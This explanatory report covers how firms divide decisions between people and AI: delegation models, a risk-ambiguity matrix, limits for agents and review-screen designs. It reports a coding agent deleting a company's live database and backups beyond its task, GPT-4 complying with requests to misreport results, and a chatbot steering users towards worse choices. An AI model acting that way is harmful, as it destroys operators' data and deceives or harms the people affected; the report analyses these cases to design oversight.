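One response is to base the AI's authority on its record instead of its stated confidence. Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, treats the amount of authority as something a firm should keep recalculating. The firm needs a second source of recommendations that it has already validated, such as an older scoring method, and blends the two:

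final recommendation = α × AI's recommendation + (1 − α) × reference recommendation

The weight α runs from 0, where the firm ignores the AI, to 1, where it follows the AI completely. If the AI recommends a credit limit of $60,000, the lender's old scorecard gives $40,000 and α is 0.25, the limit is $45,000. The lender would raise α as it gathered evidence that the AI was reliable, and lower it when conditions became uncertain or mistakes more serious. Dixon records the AI's reported confidence separately, and argues that trust should depend mainly on evidence from outside the system.

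Nobody can directly observe an AI system's current reliability, so Dixon's method estimates it from results and takes later decisions into account when setting α. Dixon used simulations and historical market data to compare the method with five simpler policies, such as a fixed weight and a confidence threshold. Dixon's method scored highest when the AI was fragile, improving or good, but a policy that quickly moved back towards the reference did best when the AI was persistently poor.

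However, the score was "governance utility", which Dixon's method is designed to maximise, so some of its advantage comes from the choice of measure. Dixon describes its investment performance only as competitive. The blending formula also suits amounts better than yes-or-no decisions, since a lender must either approve or refuse a loan application. A lender could instead use the formula to adjust the size of loan that the AI may approve alone. In lending, where the evidence takes years to arrive, α could stay wrong for a long time.

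### What happens to effort when the AI decides

The review calculation treats p₁ as fixed, but a reviewer may work less hard once the firm has a good AI system. If so, the firm's choice of who decides affects how well the reviewer does the job. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) studies this effect by adapting Aghion and Tirole's model of authority.

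The manufacturer's search for a box supplier fits their model fairly well. The best supplier for the manufacturer would bring it a gain of B. The procurement manager prefers a different supplier, which would bring the manager a gain of b, perhaps because its sales staff are easy to deal with. That supplier is worth αB to the manufacturer, and the manufacturer's best supplier is worth βb to the manager. Both α and β are above 0 and at most 1, and higher values mean the two sides' interests are closer. Most other suppliers are so bad that nobody would choose blindly, and keeping the present supplier is worth 0 to both sides.

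The manufacturer first gives the final decision to either the manager or the AI. The manager then chooses how hard to investigate. Effort e gives the manager a probability e of learning what the suppliers are worth, at a personal cost of g(e). The AI learns this with probability E, at no extra cost. The one without the final decision then reports what it has found to the other, who chooses.

A manager with the final decision who has learned the values picks their own favourite, and otherwise takes the AI's pick if there is one. If the AI has the final decision, its pick goes ahead whenever it has one, and the manager's pick counts only when the AI has found nothing. The expected payoffs are:

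| | Manufacturer | Manager |
|---|---|---|
| Manager decides | eαB + (1 − e)EB | eb + (1 − e)Eβb − g(e) |
| AI decides | EB + (1 − E)eαB | Eβb + (1 − E)eb − g(e) |

The manager picks the effort that maximises the right-hand column. If the cost of effort is e²/2 and b is 1, this effort is e = 1 − βE when the manager decides and e = 1 − E when the AI decides. A better AI reduces effort in both cases. When the AI decides, the manager's work matters only if the AI fails, so the manager is tempted to "fall asleep at the wheel". When the manager decides, they can comfortably fall back on the AI's pick.

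Now set B = 1, α = 0.8 and β = 1, so that the manager would be equally happy with either favourite. Effort is then 1 − E whoever decides, and the manufacturer's payoff is:

| AI's chance of finding the best supplier (E) | Manager's effort | AI decides | Manager decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no AI) | 1.00 | – | 0.80 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
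| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.91 | 0.89 |

Installing free software that finds the best supplier half the time lowers the manufacturer's payoff from 0.80 to 0.70, because the manager does half as much work. The manufacturer does better with the AI than without it only if E is above 0.75 when the AI decides, or above 0.8 when the manager decides. A mediocre AI system can therefore leave the manufacturer worse off than having none, even though its recommendations are sound.

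In this example the AI should always have the final decision if the manufacturer uses it at all. The gap between the two columns is (1 − α)E(1 − E), which is never negative. (The paper prints (1 − α)(1 − 2E)B, which is the rate at which the gap changes as E rises, and infers that weaker AI favours human authority. With these numbers it doesn't.)

The manufacturer does better leaving the final decision to the manager when the manager likes the AI's picks less. Having the final decision gives managers more reason to investigate, especially those who would dislike letting the AI decide. If β and E are both 0.5, the manager's effort is 0.75 with the final decision and 0.5 without it. The manufacturer then gets 0.725 if the manager decides and 0.70 if the AI does.

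### Four kinds of AI a firm might want

Athey and colleagues distinguish four kinds of AI by who makes the final decision and whether the firm would benefit from a better system.

| | AI decides | Person decides |
|---|---|---|
| Firm wants a better AI | Replacement AI | Augmentation AI |
| Firm wants a worse AI | Unreliable AI | Antagonistic AI |

Replacement AI is good enough to make decisions, and further improvement brings the firm closer to doing without a person. Augmentation AI helps a person whose interests are close to the firm's and who keeps working as the AI improves.

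The other two sound counterintuitive. A firm would choose an unreliable AI, one worse than the technology allows, if the person's work still mattered and would drop sharply with a better system. An antagonistic AI makes some recommendations that the person dislikes, so the person works harder to avoid using them. Suppose again that β = 1, E = 0.5 and the manager decides, but half of the AI's picks are suppliers worth 0.8 to the manufacturer and only 0.2 to the manager. The manager's effort rises from 0.5 to 0.7, and the manufacturer's payoff rises from 0.65 to about 0.70. The manufacturer would still do better to remove the AI and get 0.80.

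Firms seem unlikely to ask vendors for a product that irritates its users, but withholding recommendations on doubtful cases is a mild form of unreliable AI that may also keep reviewers alert. McLaughlin and Spiess proposed withholding them for other reasons.

The model is purely theoretical, and its pessimistic results for mediocre AI depend partly on what it leaves out. In the model, the manufacturer can't pay for effort or check how hard the manager worked, but real firms can use bonuses and audits to do both. In the example, software with E = 0.5 lowers the manufacturer's payoff by 0.10 but raises the manager's by 0.125, because it saves effort. If both amounts are in dollars, the manufacturer could in principle use the software and pay the manager slightly less, leaving both better off. The model also assumes that everyone knows E, but few firms do. The warning about p₁ still holds,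 so a firm that measured its reviewers before installing a better system should measure them again afterwards.

### Sorting decisions by ambiguity and risk

Managers rarely have numbers for α, β or even p₀, so many use rougher guides. A recent one is *Designing Decision Rights for AI* (Sebastian, Weill and colleagues, 2026), from MIT's Center for Information Systems Research, which member companies fund. It sorts decisions by how clearly the data determine the answer (ambiguity) and by how serious and hard to reverse a mistake would be (risk).

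| | Low risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|
| Low ambiguity | *Routine*: automate, while a person watches for patterns | *Consequential*: automate within set limits, while people manage exceptions |
| High ambiguity | *Exploratory*: let people experiment with AI | *Strategic*: people lead, and AI supplies analysis |

Their examples come from One New Zealand, a telecommunications company that was running more than fifty AI agents in early 2026. Picking the audience for a marketing campaign is routine. Upgrading a customer's plan is consequential, because the rules are clear but a mistake can be costly. Inventing campaign ideas is exploratory, because staff can throw out the bad ones. Balancing power use across the phone network is strategic, because it trades reliability against cost. For these strategic decisions, an agent recommends what to do and people decide.

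The matrix is more useful than the cost rule for working out who should decide the rest. Sebastian and colleagues divide each decision into framing the problem, acting on it and learning from the results, and they leave some of the framing and learning to people even where AI does most of the acting. Leaders at One New Zealand, for instance, decided that the company must never get a customer's price wrong, and that limit determines which customer requests an agent may handle alone. Every agent also has a named business owner. The chief financial officer owned one that reconciles accounts and, unlike a credit officer who must confirm 120 recommendations a day, had the authority to change it or switch it off.

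Decisions can also move between categories. One New Zealand's marketing teams started by asking agents for draft content, and are now developing campaigns that agents run from start to finish and adapt to customers' behaviour. The company began with low-risk experiments and is moving gradually towards high-risk decisions, so it needs someone to notice when the existing level of supervision is no longer appropriate.

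The matrix is based on thirty interviews with 27 executives at nine companies, and nobody has tested whether firms that use it make better decisions. At One New Zealand, an agent cut the time needed to define an audience by 60%, and agents resolve more than 60% of questions in the company's app. These results measure speed and volume, not how often the agents are right. Two sensible managers could also put the same case in different boxes of the matrix. A manager with ten years of repayment data might consider a bakery loan unambiguous, while one who notices that the bakery opened last spring might consider it highly ambiguous.

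Combining size and reversibility under "risk" is also awkward, because the size of a decision often doesn't indicate how easily it can be reversed, and with AI agents, reversibility may matter more. A firm can easily reverse a $50,000 transfer between its own accounts, but it can't recall an email that reveals a customer's medical condition, even though the email costs nothing to send.

### The PocketOS deletion

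PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to run their businesses. Its programming agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's entire live database. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* dates the deletion to 24 April 2026.

The founder, Jeremy Crane, published an account that ABC News covered in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026). The agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of a system that programmers use for testing, when it found login details that didn't match. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume held by Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's data. That volume held the live database and its backups. Three months of reservations disappeared in about nine seconds. Railway restored the data from separate disaster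 backups within 30 minutes of its chief executive hearing about the problem, but by Crane's account the disruption had lasted 30 hours.

Crane objected that nothing had asked for confirmation, and wanted destructive operations to need "confirmation that cannot be auto-completed by an agent". Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, instead pointed out that the agent held a digital key, or token, with full permissions. He conceded that the agent had used an old route into the system that lacked Railway's usual delay before deletion. Crane and Cooper are probably both right, since either a narrower key or a delay would have prevented most of the damage.

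Crane also confronted the agent and published its reply, in which it claimed to have guessed that the deletion would affect only the staging copy. The reply is weak evidence about the cause, because a language model composes such an explanation afterwards and may produce one that is only plausible. Crane's comment to ABC that "every tool we've built is for a human in the loop" is more useful. A programmer whose key gives access to everything will usually hesitate before deleting a volume, and firms have relied on that hesitation without writing it down as a safeguard.

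### Limits for AI agents

The most basic limit is on permissions. An agent's keys should give it access only to what its task requires, so an agent working on a test copy should be unable to reach live data. If the PocketOS agent's key had been restricted this way, the same wrong guess could have destroyed only the test copy. A written instruction not to touch live data is much weaker, because the agent has to follow it and correctly recognise which data are live.

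Spending caps do the same for money. A cap on each payment isn't enough, because an agent limited to $500 can still make a hundred payments of $499. The manufacturer's purchasing agent would also need a daily limit, and probably one per supplier. The most it can lose is then roughly the daily cap multiplied by the number of days before somebody notices. With a cap of $2,000 and a check every three days, that is $6,000. The manufacturer can decide whether it could bear that loss without knowing how often the agent makes mistakes, which is especially useful when the agent is new.

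A firm can also make actions reversible. Railway responded to the PocketOS deletion by adding delays to the old route and to the deletion of backups. The manufacturer could hold an agent's payments until the next morning, or its orders to suppliers for a few hours. This slows the work, and it helps only if somebody checks the actions during the delay. Some actions can't wait, such as cutting power to an overheating machine.

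When an action is neither small nor reversible, the agent should stop and refer it to a person. The firm should define the triggers by things it can check independently of the agent, such as the amount, a new bank account or any deletion of live data, and not only by whether the agent reports being unsure, because an agent that is confident in a wrong guess won't ask for help. The firm should also keep the number of triggers small. Users of Claude Code approved 93% of its permission requests, and a manager who receives sixty requests a day will probably give the important one no more attention than the rest.

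Staged autonomy means starting an agent with little freedom and giving it more as its record grows. One New Zealand introduces agents to small groups of customers before extending them to more. The lender could start with advice, then move one type of loan at a time to approval, veto and finally audit. How long each stage should last depends on the error rate the firm can accept. If an agent handles n cases with no mistakes, the firm can be about 95% confident that the agent's error rate is below 3/n. Showing a rate under 1% therefore takes 300 cases without a mistake, and 3,000 for a rate under 0.1%.

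This arithmetic holds only if future cases resemble past ones and the agent stays the same. A vendor's update can change the agent overnight, so the firm should probably move an updated agent back a stage. A good record is also weak evidence about rare disasters. An agent might complete thousands of routine programming tasks before it meets mismatched login details, and its clean record on those tasks would be a poor reason to give it access to the live database.

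### Vague goals and dishonest results

Even when a firm limits what an agent can do, the person instructing it can still ask for something they shouldn't, and may find that easier if they never have to say it outright. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) reports thirteen experiments on whether people cheat more when a machine does the cheating.

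In the first, 597 people took part in a standard test of honesty. They watched the results of ten die rolls in private and earned one cent for each point reported, so reporting a six paid six cents whatever the die showed. One group reported the rolls themselves. The others delegated the reporting to a machine in one of three ways:

| How people gave instructions | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
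| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Wrote a rule for what to report after each roll | about 75% |
| Chose example data to train the machine | about 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | 12–16% |

The last range covers two experiments from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*. In the second, 801 people could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and they behaved much like the people who had been given no choice.

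Köbis and colleagues attribute the pattern to how people feel about their own cheating. People who write "if the die shows one, report six" can't avoid knowing that they are cheating, but if they only turn a dial towards profit, they can leave the method to the machine and think better of themselves.

The last drop is steep partly because of how the researchers counted honesty. Only one of the dial's seven positions counted as honest, so a person choosing at random would have looked honest 14% of the time, compared with 33% when choosing among three sets of training data. But people weren't choosing at random. Between a third and a half of the cheaters chose maximum profit, two to three times what chance would produce. The main findings also held when the researchers compared the reported numbers instead of the categories.

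The results were milder when people instructed agents in ordinary language, as managers increasingly do. About 25% of people asked for some cheating in the die-roll task, and they were not detectably more likely to ask it of a machine than of another person. The larger difference was in how often the agents complied. When the instructions amounted to "please cheat for the maximum", people acting as agents complied 42% of the time and GPT-4 complied 93% of the time, even though the people would have earned a bonus for complying. In a second task, under-reporting income to avoid a tax that went to the Red Cross, people complied 26% of the time and GPT-4 61%.

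These models were old by late 2026, and newer ones may refuse more often. The researchers also tested warnings and found that an explicit ban on misreporting die rolls, placed at the end of the user's own instructions, worked better than a general reminder about fairness. However, a firm can write such a ban only for the kinds of dishonesty it anticipates.

The stakes were a few cents, and the participants had no employer, colleagues or prospect of an investigation. But the conditions that produced the most cheating, a profit target and no need to specify the method, are common in business. A lender that tells an agent to "maximise recoveries" from late borrowers creates both. An employee given that instruction might refuse to threaten borrowers with penalties that don't exist. Such refusals give firms some protection, which they may lose without noticing when they replace staff with agents.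 When a goal rewards misconduct, a named manager should therefore write down which methods are forbidden, even though this removes the vagueness that makes delegation convenient.

### The AI companies' own dispute

In November 2026, leaders of AI companies argued publicly about how much people should ever hand over to AI. According to *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 25 November, a common view inside Anthropic was that humanity should surrender some decision-making power to superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people. Mills reports that those who hold this view think refusing to hand over control becomes irrational or even unethical once AI can demonstrably prevent disasters or cure diseases better than any person. They compare handing over control with giving up driving once self-driving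 cars are safer.

Mills also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said in February that in life-critical and safety-critical cases "we really want to turn it over" to AI. But Amodei also said there would be "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", even if people made worse decisions.

Rivals had already objected to the general idea, without naming Anthropic. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, wrote in a post on 22 November, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI" (Giella, 2026, *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said, "I want people to have the agency over the future" (quoted in Mills). He also called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*).

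Amodei replied on the day of the Axios report that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that neither efficiency nor security could justify giving up legitimacy or self-determination. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he too used the words "terrible idea", but about handing governance to AI. He called his view "mixed" on automating particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that Amodei then accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". Axios stood by its original story.

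The leaders mostly agree in their public statements. They all oppose letting AI govern society, while selling systems that take over more and more work, and each has a commercial interest in how the public sees the question. The clearest disagreement is between Amodei's public position and what Axios's unnamed sources say some Anthropic employees believe, though outsiders can't easily check those sources' account.

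Amodei's distinction between governing and completing a task is useful to a firm, but it blurs as the firm grows. Approving one bakery's loan is a task. If a single model decides nearly every small-business loan in a region, whoever sets its cut-off is also deciding which kinds of business can open there. The comparison with self-driving cars has a similar limit. Almost everyone agrees that fewer crashes are better, so crash statistics can justify letting the car drive. But people disagree about how many risky bakeries a lender should support, and a lower default rate can't resolve that disagreement.

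## Which designs keep the person deciding?

Once the lender has chosen which loans need an officer, it has to design the screen on which the officer decides. A good screen can weaken anchoring, make checking easier and reduce the fear of contradicting the system, but it can't make up for a quota of 120 files a day.

A useful design has to help officers choose which recommendations to override. Getting them to override more often is fairly easy but achieves little on its own. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested several ways of presenting advice from an AI system that was right 75% of the time, such as breaking the advice into parts or explaining it in ordinary language. These changed how often people followed the AI, but not how well they told good advice from bad. Overrides were more than twice as likely to introduce a mistake as to correct one. Random overrides would have rejected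 three correct recommendations for every wrong one, so people were not much better than chance at choosing what to override.

### Judging before seeing the recommendation

In the simplest design, the officer reads the file, enters "approve" or "refuse", and only then sees the system's recommendation. The officer can still change the answer. Recording an answer first addresses anchoring, because the recommendation can't influence the officer's initial judgment.

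In *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, Yan (2026) randomly assigned 240 trainee teachers at a Chinese university to judge 12 classroom scenarios before seeing AI advice, after seeing it, or without any. For each scenario, they chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. Half of the AI's recommendations contained a deliberate mistake phrased in professional-sounding language.

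| | Judged first | Saw the AI's advice first |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when the AI was right | 65.2% | 66.2% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 53.5% | 37.3% |
| Copied the AI's wrong answer completely | 25.8% | 46.8% |

When the AI was wrong, trainees who had judged first did about as well as those who had no AI, while those who saw the advice first did clearly worse. Judging first seems to have removed most of the harm from bad advice. The one-point loss when the AI was right could easily be due to chance, but the experiment was too small to rule out a larger loss.

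Bad advice was also far more common in this experiment than a firm would tolerate. If the AI were wrong 10% of the time and the other percentages stayed the same, judging first would raise accuracy from 63.3% to 64.0%. It would lower accuracy slightly if the error rate were below about 6%. The lender would therefore gain most from this design where its system is least reliable, such as on loans to new businesses.

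The main drawback is time, since the officer has to read every file handled this way. A hurried officer could also enter a quick "approve" and wait for the system's answer. Asking for a risk estimate as well as a decision might discourage this, though an officer could make up the estimate too.

Another design never shows the person the AI's answer. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) examines a procedure in which a person and an AI system judge each case separately, and a person, uninfluenced by the AI, approves the final choice. In a comparison based on more than 50,000 human choices, this procedure did better than giving people AI advice with explanations, except when the people were no more accurate than a coin toss.

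The lender could do something similar with the second officer from the earlier example, who settled disagreements between the first officer and the system without seeing either answer. They disagreed on 26% of files, so the two officers would do 126 readings for every 100 loans.

### Other ways to make people stop and think

Judging first is one of several *cognitive forcing functions*, steps that interrupt quick judgments and push people to reason more carefully. Doctors use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" for this purpose. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), the best-known test with AI advice, showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with one that had a similar flavour but fewer carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

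Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others went through one of three forcing steps: they answered before seeing the suggestion and could then revise, waited 30 seconds for it, or clicked a button to see it. When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people who went through a forcing step followed its suggestion 48% of the time and found the right ingredient 27% of the time. Those who saw the suggestion immediately followed it 64% of the time and found the right ingredient 8% of the time.

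That was a large improvement, but people with no AI found the right ingredient 49% of the time on the same questions. The forcing steps therefore recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to bad advice. They did not detectably change accuracy across all the questions, because they also make people rely less on correct advice, as *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) points out. Buçinca and colleagues found no detectable differences among the three steps, so their experiment gives the lender no reason to prefer one.

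Participants also found the forcing designs more complex, and they relied less on wrong advice in the designs they liked and trusted less. A firm that chose software by staff preference might therefore pick the version in which staff follow the most wrong advice. People who enjoy hard thinking benefited more from forcing. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised their share of completely correct answers from 2% to 11%. Among the rest, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which could be due to chance, although both groups got better at spotting the right ingredient.

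A newer experiment suggests that a small interruption can work as well as a demanding one. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), 150 people planned a trip and a work presentation with a chatbot that tried to steer them, for example towards an expensive hotel with a lower rating. People who got no warning followed the steered recommendations 71.7% of the time. A brief warning at the moment of steering cut this to 53.7%. When people also had to write a reply to the warning, the rate was not detectably different from the rate with no warning.

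Writing the reply may have taken attention that people needed to examine the chatbot's message, but the experiment did not measure attention. With only 30 people in each group, it could also have missed a modest benefit from writing the reply. The result for the brief warning is firmer, but it covers only recommendations meant to steer people, so a warning that made them suspicious of all advice, even good advice, would have looked just as successful.

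People who saw the brief warning resisted manipulation more often but didn't report noticing more of it. *AI Watchdog* therefore describes such a warning as a second layer of persuasion and recommends independent audits of whatever produces it. The lender would face the same problem if its risk department wrote the warnings. An officer who refuses a loan because of a warning isn't obviously deciding more freely than one who approves a loan because of a recommendation.

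### "Look here" or "do this"

An *attention signal* marks a decision as important without recommending anything, while an *action signal* recommends what to do. On a loan file, an attention signal might mark a letter that arrived yesterday. This helps an officer with limited time see where to focus their effort.

INSEAD Knowledge's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?* describes a chess experiment that compared nudging people with telling them what to do. Chess software is much better than any person and can measure the quality of every move. The experiment comes from a 2025 working paper, *Action vs. Attention Signals for Human-AI Collaboration*, by Stefanos Poulidis of the business school INSEAD, H. Ge, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani.

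About 300 players from 55 countries took part, including 36 with official master titles. Each played full games under three conditions. In some games, the software showed the best move at certain critical moments. In others, it marked such moments as important but didn't suggest a move, and in the rest it gave no help.

Players did better with either signal than with none. Action signals, which showed the best move, improved the immediate move the most, but players then made more mistakes and took longer to decide once they had no help. The researchers call this the "uncharted waters" effect. Attention signals improved the immediate move by less, but players also played better in the moves that followed. Expert players got over 70% of the benefit of action signals from attention signals alone, while weaker players benefited less from them. INSEAD Knowledge doesn't report how much performance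 dropped after action signals, so it is hard to tell how much a firm should worry about it.

The researchers think the recommended moves reduced players' effort and broke their concentration, and one player said, "I got lazy". But a player who kept trying just as hard could also struggle after a recommended move. *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (2026) argues that the best move for a perfect player can lead a person into a position they don't know how to handle. It proposes recommending the move that works best given how that person is likely to continue.

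The difference matters for lending. If recommendations make people lazy, an officer who has just followed one may read the next business's file less carefully. If the problem is that recommendations put people in unfamiliar positions, the officer would read the next file as carefully as usual but struggle later with the same borrower, for instance when renegotiating a bakery's loan without ever having understood why the bakery qualified.

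Attention signals can also turn into recommendations. If the system marks only bad news, officers will soon learn that a mark means "refuse". The lender could reduce this effect by marking surprisingly good news too, and by saying what is unusual instead of colouring the file red.

An experiment with lending staff may support telling people what to do. In *Calibrated Coarsening*, Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) asked 150 loan officers, underwriters and processors to judge simplified versions of real applications. Some saw no AI output, some saw a full risk score, and some saw only whether the score was above or below a threshold. With the threshold at 50%, the above-or-below signal made them 4 percentage points more accurate than the full score and 6 points more accurate than no AI. They also decided about 7% faster than with the full score.

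But these specialists knew nothing useful about the applicants that the AI didn't, so they would have done best to follow its signal every time. Dreyfuss and Hoong estimate that the simpler signal closed 40% of the gap between decisions made with the full score and the best possible use of the information. If 4 points is 40% of the gap, always following the signal would have gained about another 6 points. A lender could use this result to help staff defer to a more accurate AI, but where officers have nothing to add, it would be simpler to let the software decide.

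Dreyfuss and Hoong also found that gains from the AI differed widely between people. Specialists with less experience gained more, and men gained nearly four times as much as women, who performed equally well without the AI but were less willing to rely on it. A screen that helps one officer may therefore do little for another.

### Evidence without a verdict

The computer scientist Tim Miller proposed removing the recommendation altogether. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) describes his alternative, *evaluative AI*, which can rule out unlikely options and gives evidence for and against each of the others. The person chooses which options to explore. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) describes such a system for diagnosing skin lesions. It presents several plausible diagnoses, such as melanoma and basal cell carcinoma, with the evidence for and against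 each.

If the system makes no recommendation, the fearful officer has no override to justify to a manager. An explanation doesn't offer this advantage.

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built a version using a measure called the weight of evidence. For a loan, it could be written:

weight of evidence for default = ln [P(evidence if the borrower defaults) ÷ P(evidence if the borrower repays)]

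Suppose 30% of businesses that default had a bounced payment in the year before they applied, compared with 10% of those that repay. A bounced payment then has a weight of ln(0.30/0.10), or about +1.10. If 20% of defaulters and 50% of repayers had rising sales, that sign has a weight of ln(0.20/0.50), or about −0.92. For an applicant with both, the two weights nearly cancel. If 10% of all applicants default and the two facts are otherwise unrelated, the applicant's risk is about 12%, only slightly above the average. An officer who saw just "12%" would think the application was ordinary, but the weights show one good sign and one bad one, which gives the officer a reason to find out why the payment bounced.

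Le and colleagues found that people given evidence in this form were more accurate and relied less on the AI than people given a recommendation or only an explanation. But they rejected good advice slightly more often than people given a recommendation did.

Other tests have been less encouraging. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) found no significant improvement in decisions. Its system showed evidence only when people asked for it, and they made limited use of it. Benk and Miller's experiment also found no difference in performance.

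The case for evaluative AI is therefore stronger for keeping the choice with the person than for improving accuracy. But the person keeps the choice only if they read the evidence, because an officer who just counts the plus and minus signs is treating the list as a recommendation.

### Explanations that make checking cheaper

Asking the system to explain itself, which is probably where many firms would start, often fails, according to Buçinca and colleagues. They argue that people rarely study each explanation and instead take its presence as a sign that the system is competent. The people in their experiment who found the right ingredient only 8% of the time when the AI was wrong had all received explanations.

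Explanations are better judged by whether they make an AI's recommendations easier to check. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* supports this with five experiments in which 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI.

"The application was assessed on 214 factors" fails this test because the officer can't use it. "The tax return shows $18,000 less income than the bank statements" passes if the screen shows the two figures side by side. The officer can then check the discrepancy in seconds, while finding it could have taken most of the 12 minutes needed to read the file.

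This kind of explanation can't reveal information the system never received, such as a late letter about the bakery's bankrupt customer. A list of the documents the system used, with their dates, would let the officer spot the gap. It would also show an officer who otherwise defers to the system when not to.

### Approving the work of AI agents

The firm must also decide when an AI agent should ask for approval, because asking at nearly every step can lead to approval fatigue. Researchers have tested single recommendations much more than the alternatives, so the case for the alternatives rests mostly on reasoning.

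One alternative is for a person to approve the agent's plan before it starts. The manufacturer's purchasing agent might propose to get prices from five box suppliers, drop any that can't deliver within a week, and order 20,000 boxes from the cheapest. The procurement manager can see that this plan ignores reliability and add that criterion before the agent contacts anyone. If the manager approved each step separately, the agent would ask to make five harmless price requests and then to place an order, having already chosen the supplier.

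But a plan is also an AI recommendation, and the manager may approve it without thinking. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) studies steps that push people to think about such plans in AI-assisted writing, and warns that too much disruption can overload people and worsen their performance. A less disruptive step would be to leave one important item blank, such as the highest acceptable price, so that the manager has to supply a number instead of agreeing with the agent's.

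Approval should also cover only the actions in the plan. PocketOS's agent began with a routine task, and no sensible plan for it would have included deleting a storage volume. An agent should have to stop and get approval before doing anything outside its plan, and narrow permissions should enforce this even if the agent misjudges the situation.

If an AI agent asks only at consequential steps, the manager has more time for each. Suppose the purchasing agent makes 60 requests a day and the manager spends ten seconds on each, or ten minutes in total. A payment to a new bank account then gets the same ten seconds as a request to open a price list. In the same ten minutes, the manager could spend four on the plan and three on each of two consequential steps. But nobody would look at the other 58 actions beforehand, so the firm needs to be confident that they are harmless or reversible.

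Finally, refusing should be as easy as agreeing. The two buttons should be equally prominent, with neither preselected, and a refusal shouldn't need more explanation than an approval. What happens after a refusal matters more, because if refusing stops the task and leaves the manager to finish it by hand, the manager will tend to approve however well the buttons are designed. The agent should therefore offer a workable alternative with each request, such as keeping the current supplier for another month.

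For actions that can't be undone, silence should also count as a refusal. Clinicians in the palliative care trial let most automatic referrals stand, and a busy manager might do the same with an agent's payments. This rule will sometimes leave urgent work waiting overnight, so the firm needs someone else who can answer.

### Working some cases without AI

All these designs need someone who can judge a case unaided, and the study of Polish endoscopists gave some reason to worry that this ability may not last. Experiments on learning add to that worry. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles alone, then with AI available to some groups, then alone again. Their unaided scores rose by 1.95 points without AI, 1.66 with expensive AI and 1.32 with cheap AI. The evidence for the difference between no AI and cheap AI was weak (p < 0.10 in a one-sided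 test).

People also scored higher with AI than they did alone afterwards. A manager who sees only the decisions an officer makes with AI could therefore overestimate the officer's own skill.

A larger effect appeared in high school mathematics, where a standard ChatGPT interface raised pupils' grades in practice sessions by 48% but lowered their grades in exams without AI by 17%, according to a study cited in *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026). *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports that even brief help from AI can make people give up sooner and do worse when they work alone. The paper also suggests that people lose an accurate sense of their own ability, which reviewers need to know when to trust their own judgment over the system's. The AI in those experiments gave complete answers on demand, so software that revealed less of the answer might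 do less harm.

AI can also help people learn. *When the Scaffold Stays On* reports that training with chess computers raised players' ratings by about 11 points a year, and that AI trainers improved learning in another board game. This may be because the players have to find moves themselves before they learn what was wrong with them.

The lender could apply this by giving each officer two finished loans a day to judge without AI, then showing whether the borrower repaid. Officers would learn the outcome immediately, and practising on old loans puts no live applicant at risk. At 12 minutes each, the two loans would take 24 minutes, about 6% of a seven-hour day. No experiment has established how many cases a professional needs, so two is a guess. Officers also can't learn from old loans which refusals were mistaken, because refused applicants have no repayment record.

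### The credit officer's screen, redesigned

The officer opens the bakery's file on the new screen and sees no score or recommendation. Two notes mark what is unusual: the bakery opened last spring, and a letter arrived after the system scored the application. The officer reads the file, enters "refuse" and estimates the risk of default at 35%.

The screen then lists evidence for and against repayment, with links to the documents, and shows which ones the system used. The officer can revise the answer, and the lender keeps both versions. If the final answer matches the system's, the decision on the loan is settled. In this case the system recommended approval and the officer's final answer is different, so the file goes to a second officer, who sees neither answer and makes the final decision.

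The first officer has contradicted the system without having to override it, because nobody knew its recommendation. That should help the fearful officer more than any explanation could. The lender also now asks for a written justification on about one file a day, chosen at random, whatever the officer decided. Previously, it asked for one only when an officer disagreed with the system.

| Part of the screen | Problem it addresses | What it rests on |
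|---|---|---|
| Notes on what is unusual | Effort | The chess experiment described by INSEAD Knowledge; using it for loans is a judgment |
| Decision before any recommendation | Anchoring | Experiments by Yan and by Buçinca and colleagues; asking for a risk estimate is a judgment |
| Evidence for and against | Deferring to a verdict | Experiments with mixed results |
| Links to documents | Effort | Experiments on explanations that make checking easier |
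| List of documents the system used | Information it never saw | Judgment |
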